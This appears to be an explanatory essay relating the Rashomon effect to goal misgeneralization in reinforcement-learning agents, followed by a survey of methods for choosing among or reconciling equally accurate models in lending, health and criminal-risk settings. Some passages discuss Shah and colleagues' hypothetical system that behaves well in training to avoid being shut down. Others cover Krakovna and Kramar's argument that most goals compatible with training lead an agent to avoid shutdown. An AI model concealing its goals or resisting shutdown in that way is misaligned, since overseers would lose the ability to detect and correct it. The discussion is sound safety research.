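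However, the line between training and new situations can move. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned reward by chopping trees, which regrew faster when more of them were left. The agent learned continuously, with no separate deployment phase. At first it was so clumsy that chopping faster always earned more reward, so its experience was consistent with both chopping sustainably and chopping as fast as possible. Once it became skilled, it usually felled every tree and then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. The agent's own improvement had created the situation in which the two goals differed. A Rashomon set for such an agent has to be defined relative to its experience up to a particular moment.

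Shah and colleagues also describe a hypothetical system with an undesired goal that behaves well throughout training to avoid being shut down by its developers. During training it acts exactly like the intended system, so it belongs to the Rashomon set even at ε = 0. Adding more training situations would exclude it only if it mistook one of them for deployment.

### From possible goals to likely goals

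A policy can be in the Rashomon set without being a likely result of training, and the theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* does not settle how likely training is to return a given policy. Apicella and colleagues use a separate term, the *empirical Rashomon set*, for the good models that particular training procedures reach. The distinction matters in CoinRun, where different seeds repeatedly produced the same proxy goal. If every near-optimal policy were equally likely, the seeds should have produced varied behaviour.

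A defender of the argument can reply by adding a probability to the set. Let P(π) be the probability that training returns policy π. If training always returns a near-optimal policy, the probability that it produces an agent with goal G is

P(G) = Σ P(π) · 1[π pursues G in new situations], with the sum over all π in S(ε).

The Rashomon set determines which policies appear in the sum, and inductive bias determines the weight of each one. A consistent failure across seeds means that most of the weight is on policies with the same wrong goal.

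The mouse that had to find cheese on a dish is a simple example. Six identical input grids marked the dish, and one marked the cheese. A linear model could score each cell of the maze by a weighted sum of these seven inputs. In training, the cheese is always on the dish, so all seven inputs are 1 in that cell, and the score there should be 1. Any seven weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. When the dish and the cheese are in different cells, the model scores the dish higher if the six dish weights add up to more than ½.

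Suppose the starting weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Because the seven inputs are identical in training, it changes all seven weights by the same amount. If the starting weights add up to s, each weight rises by (1 − s)/7. The six dish weights then have a total with mean 6/7 and variance 6σ²/7, which gives these probabilities of preferring the dish:

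| Grids that mark the dish | σ = 1 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 65% | 99.99% |

With six dish grids, the same weight settings fit perfectly for every σ, so both columns have the same Rashomon set. But smaller starting weights turn a moderate preference for the proxy into a near certainty.

In this linear example, gradient descent gives exactly the same probabilities as drawing weights at random and keeping only those that fit. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested how nearly this holds for neural networks. They used tasks with two possible labels and treated two networks as the same function f if they gave the same answers on a test set. For a given experiment, they typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks until each fitted all the training data S, and counted how often each function appeared. They compared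 these frequencies with

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

for every function that fits S. P(f) is the probability that a network with random weights computes f, and P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. In the terms used earlier, P(S) is the Rashomon ratio at ε = 0, with the distribution of random weights as the prior.

The two sets of probabilities agreed closely across several architectures, data sets and versions of gradient descent. Among functions that fit the training data perfectly, P(f | S) varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude and was much higher for simple functions with few test errors. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the relation between weights and functions is the main source of inductive bias, and that the optimiser and its settings have smaller effects.

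*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) states a general form of this idea, the *volume hypothesis*, which holds that, apart from the loss, the kinds of networks gradient descent produces depend mainly on how much of the weight space each kind occupies. A forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, extends the idea to goals. A simple goal, such as reaching the end of the level, should need fewer specific weights than a more complex one, so it would leave more weights free, fill a larger volume and be easier for training to find.

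This could explain why every copy of the CoinRun agent learned the same proxy, but the post reports no experiments. A commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than volume. We can't tell from the dish experiment which matters more, because extra dish grids both create more ways to follow the dish and make gradient descent raise the total dish weight six times as fast as the cheese weight.

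The evidence for the volume hypothesis is disputed even for classifiers. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) object that Mingard and colleagues' argument rests on strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide networks. They also describe two tests with opposite results. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fitted up to 32 training examples, and the resulting networks did worse on new data than trained ones. Yang and colleagues used much more data and found that typical well-fitting networks often did at least as well as trained ones.

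Pakman and colleagues studied sizes in between, using image classifiers whose weights could only be +1 or −1. Their program changed a few weights at a time and avoided each combination of training and test accuracy more strongly the more often it had visited it. Once the program visits all combinations about equally, how strongly it avoids each one gives an estimate of how many weight settings produce it. The table compares test accuracies for their basic network on handwritten digits.

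| Training images | Typical random network that fits | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

The advantage of gradient descent shrank with more data in most of the comparisons, but at 600 images it was still at least 5 percentage points in all of them. Volume therefore seems to explain much but not all of the inductive bias, and to explain the least when data are scarce.

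The experiments do not support applying these results to goals, because they measured accuracy on test data much like the training data. More runs with the coin on the right could make policies more alike in those runs without determining how they behave when the coin is on the left. Pakman and colleagues similarly point out that how well a network generalises depends on the test distribution as well as the training set. A bias towards functions that are accurate on familiar inputs therefore need not favour the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn when they depend on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback, in which case a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong goal.

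The premise about the intended goal therefore holds in a limited sense. The designer's intention can influence the result only through the reward, the training situations, the architecture and other training choices. This does not mean that the result is random.

### Why the agent stays competent

In the corridor, 8 of the 16 policies that tied in training paced back and forth when the coin was on the left. In longer corridors, competent policies become a tiny minority. If each end is d steps from the start, a fraction 2⁻ᵈ of the tied policies walks to the left end, the same fraction walks to the right end, and the rest pace forever. With d = 10, 99.8% of them pace. By this count, underspecification usually causes a loss of capability and only rarely causes goal misgeneralization.

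But this count treats the move in each cell as a separate choice. A neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so what it learns about moving in one affects how it moves in others. When researchers retrained maze agents with different seeds, nearly all of them could still reach objects efficiently in new tests. Langosco and colleagues regard varied training as a prerequisite for goal misgeneralization, because agents trained without enough variety tend to memorise sequences of actions that fail as soon as something changes.

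They also suggest that capability roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment works, and the goal to understanding what it rewards. This may explain why capability survives more often than the goal. CoinRun levels constantly test whether the agent can get past enemies and obstacles, so a policy that can't loses return and drops out of the Rashomon set. But a policy that ignores the coin loses no return if the coin is always at the end. More varied levels would then remove incompetent policies and keep those with the proxy goal, unless the new levels also separated the coin from the end.

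Goal misgeneralization requires more than a large Rashomon set. The policies that training is likely to return must also be similarly competent, and they must either have different goals or share a wrong one. The definition of a Rashomon set does not imply these conditions.

The distinction is also harder to draw for classifiers. Langosco and colleagues mention adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a classifier makes a mistake. Researchers disagree about whether such a mistake is a defect or a competent use of a feature that people ignore. An agent's behaviour usually gives clearer evidence, because an agent needs skill to avoid ten obstacles even if it ends up in the wrong place.

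### Counting goals

We can say that the policies in a set pursue different goals only if we have a rule for assigning goals to policies. Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld shows why assigning goals is difficult. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. It can also collect shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were valuable. When they tested it for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters but then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

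Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum of goals that fit this training, from always preferring shields to preferring them only while monsters are around. The agent's behaviour in the test fell between these extremes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes, so the longer training had largely settled which goal the agent learned. But the shorter training left open no definite number of goals, since there are two if one counts only the extremes and indefinitely many if one counts every degree of preference for shields.

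One policy can also fit several goals. Shah and colleagues accept this and define goals relative to a setting, so an agent may have no unique goal even when its behaviour is fully known. The goals of moving right, reaching the end and touching the wall all fit the CoinRun agent's behaviour until researchers made the wall permeable.

A workable rule is to fix a list of candidate goals and a set of new situations, and to say that a policy pursues a goal if its return under that goal is close to the best possible in those situations. The result depends on which goals are listed. In the corridor, the 8 pacing policies pursue neither the coin nor the right end, but they are optimal for a third goal that gives a point for every step the run continues. If that goal is added to the list, the same behaviour counts as competent. Similarly, the goals that Langosco and colleagues infer depend on the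 prior over reward functions in their definition.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) define something close to a Rashomon set of goals. Their *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the trained agent's actions in the training situations are optimal. They assume the agent learns a goal drawn uniformly at random from this set, and ask whether it would accept being shut down in a new situation.

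The proof uses the fact that training places no limits on rewards in situations that never occurred. If a goal makes shutdown the best action, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can keep revisiting produces another goal in the set. The agent can collect the swapped reward repeatedly, so under the new goal it does better by avoiding shutdown. If there are n such states, and the agent gives enough weight to future rewards, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead it to avoid shutdown, which is at least 90% when there are nine states.

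The same assumption gives an implausible prediction in the corridor. Suppose the coin is on the left, and each of the five cells has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, which the agent receives on arriving. The agent can collect a reward at an end only once, because the run stops there, but it can collect rewards from the inner cells repeatedly. With the discount factor of 0.9, pacing forever is best for more than 98% of these reward functions. In the count of policies, only 50% paced. A claim about "most" goals or "most" policies therefore means little without a justification for the probabilities it assumes.

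The CoinRun agent ran to the end of the level rather than collecting arbitrary rewards, which is evidence against a uniform draw. Krakovna and Kramar list the uniform draw among their simplifying assumptions and call for research on how likely it is to hold. They also describe the CoinRun set as containing two types of reward function, one for the coin and one for the end of the level, but their definition allows far more because it does not constrain the rewards in unvisited states.

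### When the set excludes the intended policy

The argument is about policies that training cannot distinguish. The intended policy is not always one of them, because the hypothesis class may be unable to express it. Suppose the corridor agent cannot see the coin. It then has only 8 possible policies. Two of them tie for the best training return, and both walk to the right end, so no seed would produce an agent that fetches the coin from the left.

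Like the delivery robot that cannot climb stairs, this agent meets Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, but Shah and colleagues would call its behavior a capability failure. Shihab and colleagues define their sets relative to a chosen class of policies, which may be limited to those a particular training pipeline produces. The intended policy can therefore belong to the full Rashomon set but be missing from the set of policies that the pipeline produces.

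The reward can also exclude the intended policy, as it does when a programming error rewards the right end of the corridor even though the coin is on the left. If the coin is on the left in 10% of training runs, the policy that always fetches it has a measured return of 0.81, against 0.9 for the policy that always walks right, so the intended policy is outside the Rashomon set at ε = 0.02. The fault is then a wrongly specified reward, not goal misgeneralization, so this objection limits the argument to correct rewards but does not refute it.

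That limit may matter for language models. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) points out that a reward model learned from feedback is only a proxy for what people want. Developers also train language models in several stages with partly conflicting objectives. There may therefore be no single correct reward to use in defining a Rashomon set.

The literature uses the word underspecification for both wrongly specified goals and goal misgeneralization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) links underspecification to wrongly specified goals and attributes goal misgeneralization to limited training data, whereas Shah and colleagues attribute goal misgeneralization to underspecified feedback. The disagreement seems mostly verbal. A reward function can leave out something its designers care about, or it can be correct but the training data can cover too few situations to distinguish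 it from another reward function. Both problems can affect the same system, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes.

InstructGPT's advice on stealing from a grocery store may involve a third problem. One of its developers guessed, in a private communication to Shah and colleagues, that the ratings for informative answers to harmful questions were quite noisy, with some raters preferring such answers and others not. If the raters were evenly split, giving the advice and refusing it would be rated equally well on average, so the noise would put both behaviours in the Rashomon set. But the feedback on these questions would not have been correct, so this would be a Rashomon effect without goal misgeneralization.

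### What follows on each reading

If the Rashomon effect means conflicting predictions on the data at hand, goal misgeneralization is not a case of it. Ambiguity and discrepancy measured on the training data would then be poor signs that a model has learned the wrong goal. This is an inference from the definitions, and the corridor and open grid examples are enough to establish it.

Only some cases of goal misgeneralization meet Gross and colleagues' stricter definition, which requires policies to behave identically and differ only internally. Two agents that reach the same cell in training, one by detecting the coin and the other by detecting the wall, would qualify. A policy that ignores the coin in the 1% of training runs where the coin is on the left would not, although it may be near-optimal and have the wrong goal. Their paper does not discuss goals, so this application of the definition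 is also an inference.

On the broader reading, the Rashomon effect includes any case where models that perform similarly in training can behave differently elsewhere. Shah and colleagues' classification supports counting goal misgeneralization as a special case, and the theorem about ordinary training proves that suitable sets of policies exist. If one accepts Langosco and colleagues' definition, the exceptions are agents that could not have learned the intended policy.

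If inductive bias puts nearly all the probability on one proxy goal, a hundred retrained copies of an agent could all learn the same wrong goal, however many goals the Rashomon set contains. Their agreement would therefore be no evidence that the goal is the intended one.

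## Choosing among equally good models, or combining them

The bank's ten networks have the same score, so any reason to prefer one must come from other information. Responses to multiplicity differ mainly in what information they add.

| Response | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Choose by a second criterion | A preference, such as simplicity or fairness |
| Choose at random, or vote | No new facts about the applicants |
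| Abstain where models conflict | A person's judgement of the disputed cases |
| Reconcile the models | More outcomes from the training distribution |
| Train models to disagree, then choose | Inputs from the new distribution and a few of their outcomes |

### Choosing by a second criterion

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* argues that a large Rashomon set is mostly an opportunity. Standard programs return one model, so if a loan officer spots a flaw in it, someone has to set up and solve a new optimisation problem. With a full list of good models, a simple loop can find every one with a desired property, such as predicted risk that never rises with income.

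The paper's main example is a set of credit records that the scoring firm FICO released for a competition. Seven kinds of model, including a neural network and boosted trees, had average test accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%. An interpretable model built from small additive parts had the highest average, and a decision tree with only seven leaves reached about 72%. The organisers had thought that no interpretable model could be this accurate. The theorem that large Rashomon sets contain simpler models helps explain why an interpretable model could do so well.

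The paper therefore recommends interpretable models as the default for many high-stakes decisions, but only where outcomes are noisy and tests on similar problems have shown that such models do well.

The same loop can search for the fairest good model, and so check a lender's claim that no fairer model is as accurate. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Allocation Multiplicity* that a US lender can defend a model with discriminatory effects as a business necessity, but may still be liable if an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative exists. They also cite research in which models that were less discriminatory on the available data became more discriminatory in use.

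A second criterion measured on past applicants can leave predictions for different kinds of applicants as undetermined as accuracy did. The income-only and tenure-only models, for example, are equally simple but treat the farming district differently. A rule about how risk may change with income is more useful in that district because it restricts predictions for every possible applicant.

### Is the choice arbitrary?

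An applicant may object that another equally accurate model would have approved her. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) call this problem a "crisis of justifiability", as Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) report in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*. A second criterion for choosing a model only partly answers the objection. The bank can say it chose a small decision tree because people can understand it, but another small tree might have approved her.

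According to Jain and colleagues, Creel and Hellman call a model arbitrary only if it fails to serve the decision-maker's purposes, so no model in the Rashomon set is arbitrary in this sense. Creel and Hellman are concerned instead about many institutions using the same model, which can be unfair because the same people are then refused everywhere. They suggest that each institution choose a good model at random. Suppose 30% of good models would refuse an applicant. The probability that five lenders all refuse her is 30% if they share one randomly drawn model, but 0.2% if each draws its own independently.

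Choosing at random among good models doesn't help someone who would be rejected under every good model. Jain and colleagues studied how often this happens when places are scarce, using a partly synthetic version of a hospital's records. In one setting, 1,000 patients competed for 250 places in a care programme. Patients counted as qualified if they would have at least two chronic illnesses in the coming year, and 32% did. They collected good models in four ways and, for each model, gave the places to the patients it ranked highest. About 87% of those selected were qualified.

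They then compared these selections with all possible selections containing the same number of qualified patients. Two selections made by good models gave a patient the same outcome 95% to 99% of the time, compared with 80% for two random selections from all those possible. Between 15% and 30% of the qualified patients were not selected by any of the good models, depending on how the researchers had collected the models. Even in the least discriminatory selection made by a good model, Black patients had at least 12% more chronic illnesses than white patients, which suggests that they had to be sicker to get a place. In the least discriminatory of all possible selections, Black patients had 14% fewer chronic illnesses than white patients.

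The comparison is less damaging to the Rashomon set than it looks, because nobody could deliberately make most of the selections in the full range without knowing in advance who will become ill. In a random selection of this kind, a qualified patient gets a place 68% of the time and an unqualified one 5%, and the 80% agreement follows from those two figures alone. Jain and colleagues accept that existing information may not reveal these selections, and argue that decision-makers should collect more. Their evidence that good models can all overlook the same qualified people strongly supports doing so.

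### Voting and abstaining

The bank can train 101 networks and take a majority vote instead of choosing one. If 60% of training runs would produce a network that refuses an applicant, a single network has a 60% chance of refusing her, while the majority has a 98% chance. Training another 101 networks would therefore rarely change her result. If the runs are evenly split, however, the majority is equally likely to accept or refuse her.

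Voting can also remove some apparent unfairness. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* describes work by Cooper and colleagues on standard fairness data sets, where averaging models trained on resampled data gave fair results without any further correction. Earlier researchers may have been correcting unfairness that came from the particular model they happened to train. But Fisher and colleagues warn that many different ensembles may also fit the data well, in which case voting replaces the ambiguity among single models with ambiguity among ensembles.

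Cooper and colleagues also propose ensembles that abstain when their members disagree too much. If the bank required 90% agreement, the applicant with a 60% chance of refusal would go to a loan officer. This helps if the officer can learn something that isn't in the records, and if such cases are rare, which they were not in the apnea data.

Singh and Castillo tested a rule that gives each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of the 78 good models, which resolves doubt in the prisoner's favour. The rule wrongly flagged 27.8% of those who did not reoffend and missed 31.1% of those who did. Before the search for smaller group differences, single scoring systems averaged 43.0% and 17.0% for these two error rates. When both kinds of error counted equally, the rule did better than an ensemble or a random choice of model.

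Part of the rule's success probably comes from a gap in the training data. For the most recent years, the records included people who had reoffended but not those who had stayed out of prison, because five years had not yet passed. Models trained on these records tend to overestimate risk, which the rule partly corrects by lowering every score. The rule also depends on a value judgement, which accuracy alone cannot justify, that wrongly labelling someone dangerous is worse than missing a reoffender.

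### Reconciling two models

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) uses disagreement between models to find errors. If two models give different average risks of default for the same large group, at most one can match the group's actual default rate, which the bank can measure.

Their algorithm, Reconcile, starts with two models that predict probabilities. The user chooses d, the smallest difference in predicted risk that matters, and a, the share of applicants for whom such differences are acceptable. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

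1. Find the applicants whose two predicted risks differ by more than d. Stop if they make up less than a share a of all applicants.
2. Split them into those to whom the first model gives the higher risk and those to whom the second does.
3. Compare each model's average prediction in each group with the actual default rate. Choose the model and group for which the squared error, multiplied by the group's share of applicants, is largest.
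4. Add the average error, rounded to a fixed grid, to that model's predictions for everyone in that group.

Suppose the first model predicts a 30% risk of default for a tenth of the applicants, the second predicts 50%, and 45% of them default. The first model is further off, so the algorithm raises its predictions for them to 45%. The two models now differ by only 5 points on this group.

Each correction also makes a model more accurate. The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. Adding Δ to the predictions f in a group lowers the group's average squared error by

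2Δ · (average of y − f) − Δ²,

where y is the outcome. This equals Δ² if Δ is exactly the average error. The overall score therefore falls by s·Δ², where s is the group's share of all applicants. In the example, this is 0.1 × 0.15², or about 0.002.

While the models still disagree too much, one of the two groups contains at least a share a/2 of all applicants. The models' averages in that group differ by more than d, so at least one is off by more than d/2. An exact correction lowers the score by at least ad²/8, and rounding costs at most half of that. Since Brier scores cannot be negative, the process ends after at most

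16(B₁ + B₂)/(ad²)

corrections, where B₁ and B₂ are the two starting scores. At the end, the models differ by more than d for less than a share a of applicants, and neither is less accurate than before.

This seems to conflict with the proof that equally accurate classifiers can disagree on half the data. Roth and colleagues explain that multiplicity arises when the model must stay in a fixed hypothesis class, and a corrected model may fall outside that class. For example, if a regulator accepts only small decision trees, the bank may not be allowed to use a tree with a long list of corrections.

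The guarantee also covers only agreement between the models, not whether their predictions are correct. In the earlier 100-point example, f₀ and f₁ disagree on 50 points, half of them positive. Treated as probabilities, their predictions there are 100% and 0%. Reconcile moves both to 50%. The models now agree and have lower Brier scores, but a rule that used both features correctly would get every point right. Reconciling them with f₂ as well would settle 25 of the 50 points, so the final prediction depends on which models are included.

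With real data, the bank has to estimate the default rates from records that it did not use to train either model. The number of records required does not depend on how complex the models are, and Roth and colleagues call it remarkably small. But under their explicit bound, with d at 10 percentage points and a at 5%, the bank would need more than 200 million records to guarantee with 95% confidence that at most 10% of applicants remain in dispute. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee that 10,000 would be.

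For people whose predictions still differ, Roth and colleagues suggest consulting a panel of experts or using the more favourable prediction, which is feasible for institutions if such people are rare. They note that the guarantee applies to the distribution the records came from. Everyone in the farming district could therefore be among the people whose predictions still differ.

Haghighat and colleagues tested a modified version on 25 good models for each of four data sets, including COMPAS. Their method starts with the pairs of models that disagree most and keeps a correction only if it lowers the Brier score on held-out records by a set amount. It made differences of more than 5 percentage points between two models' predictions 91% to almost 100% less frequent. Its accuracy ranged from 0.7% lower to 2.6% higher than that of simple averaging.

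The method can produce some of this agreement without adding information about the applicants, because each correction may pull predictions towards the average of all 25 models as well as towards the outcomes. Haghighat and colleagues acknowledge that reconciliation cannot find errors that all the models share, so they combined it with a second method, which compares each model's predictions with the outcomes of similar people.

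The combination brought predictions closer to those outcomes, but the measure of closeness, the average absolute gap between prediction and outcome, is unreliable because it favors predictions near 0% or 100%. A simple majority vote scored best on it for all four data sets. A third method changes the labels of records that the good models confidently get wrong. This is risky because such a record may be the only evidence of an error the models share.

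### Training models to disagree

Reconciliation uses more outcomes from the original distribution, whereas *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses data from the new distribution, most of it unlabelled. In the paper's example, every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier can separate the two classes by recognising either the animal or the background, and the label of a single cow in a desert shows which one it should use.

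Ordinary training tends to find only the easier of the two rules, even with several seeds. Lee and colleagues therefore train one network with several output layers, called heads, which share the earlier layers. All heads must fit the labelled photographs. They must also make predictions on the unlabelled new photographs that are as close as possible to statistically independent. The training loss includes the *mutual information* between each pair of heads,

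Σ p(u, v) · log₂[ p(u, v) / (p(u)·p(v)) ],

where p(u, v) is the share of new photographs for which one head predicts u and the other v, and the sum covers all pairs of labels.

Rewarding disagreement alone would not ensure that the heads rely on different features, because one head could copy another and reverse its answers on the new photographs. If two heads each predict "cow" half the time, their mutual information is 1 bit whether they always agree or always disagree, and 0 when one prediction gives no information about the other. An optional further term stops a head from giving every new photograph the same label.

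To choose between the heads, Lee and colleagues obtain labels for the photographs on which they differ most and keep the head that gets the most right. In the bank's case, one head might rely on income and another on job tenure. If one of them is correct for 90% of the disputed applicants in the farming district, the bank can identify it 97% of the time from the outcomes of three such applicants. If the heads disagree on a tenth of all applicants there, selecting applicants at random would require about ten times as many outcomes.

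Lee and colleagues normally used two heads and 16 labels. In tests where a misleading feature perfectly predicted the training labels, their method did better with four labels than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. This large reduction in labels depends on having inputs from the right new distribution and on one of the heads having learned the right rule. Two heads cannot represent every function that fits the data, and if both rely on the background in different ways, more labels will only help choose the better of two bad classifiers.

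### What carries over to agents

Predicted risks can be averaged because the average of 30% and 50% is also a sensible risk, but averaging actions may not produce a sensible plan. If the coin in the corridor is on the left and the agent follows either the coin policy or the right-end policy with equal probability at every step, it wanders. Its expected return is then 0.38 under either goal, compared with 0.45 if it chose one policy at random and followed it for the whole run. Reward ensembles combine goals by averaging the scores of several reward models, but copies of a policy trained on one correct reward have no such scores to average.

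A majority vote fails for a different reason if the copies share a wrong goal. Every copy of the CoinRun agent ran to the end of the level, so a vote among them would choose to go there too. A committee would be more informative if its members differed in whatever causes the shared bias, such as the number of input grids that mark the dish in the mouse experiments. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that small variations in training add little. In the setting described earlier, 959 good networks saved during training with reshuffled data produced only 75 different selections of patients, while 997 networks trained on resampled data each produced a different selection.

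Training policies to disagree is promising in principle, since one run with the coin on the left would be enough to choose between the coin policy and the right-end policy. But developers need to be able to create that situation, as they also do for minimax regret training. They would also have to compare where policies end up, not which actions they take. Otherwise, on the open grid, training could produce two policies that take different routes to the same place.

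An agent could also ask a person for help, much as a classifier abstains, but it needs a signal for when to ask. A low expected return would not work in CoinRun, because the critic's estimate was high near the end wall even without a coin. Disagreement between copies of the agent would not work there either, since they all made the same mistake. Disagreement could work for the maze agents that had to choose between a green line and a yellow gem, because agents trained with different seeds tended to go to different objects.

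The agent could instead ask whenever a situation looks unfamiliar. But every CoinRun test level is new, and most new features are as harmless as starting in cell 2 of the corridor. Some agents also lack the information needed to notice a conflict. For example, a maze agent that uses only the green channel cannot detect a red line, so it would never ask about one.
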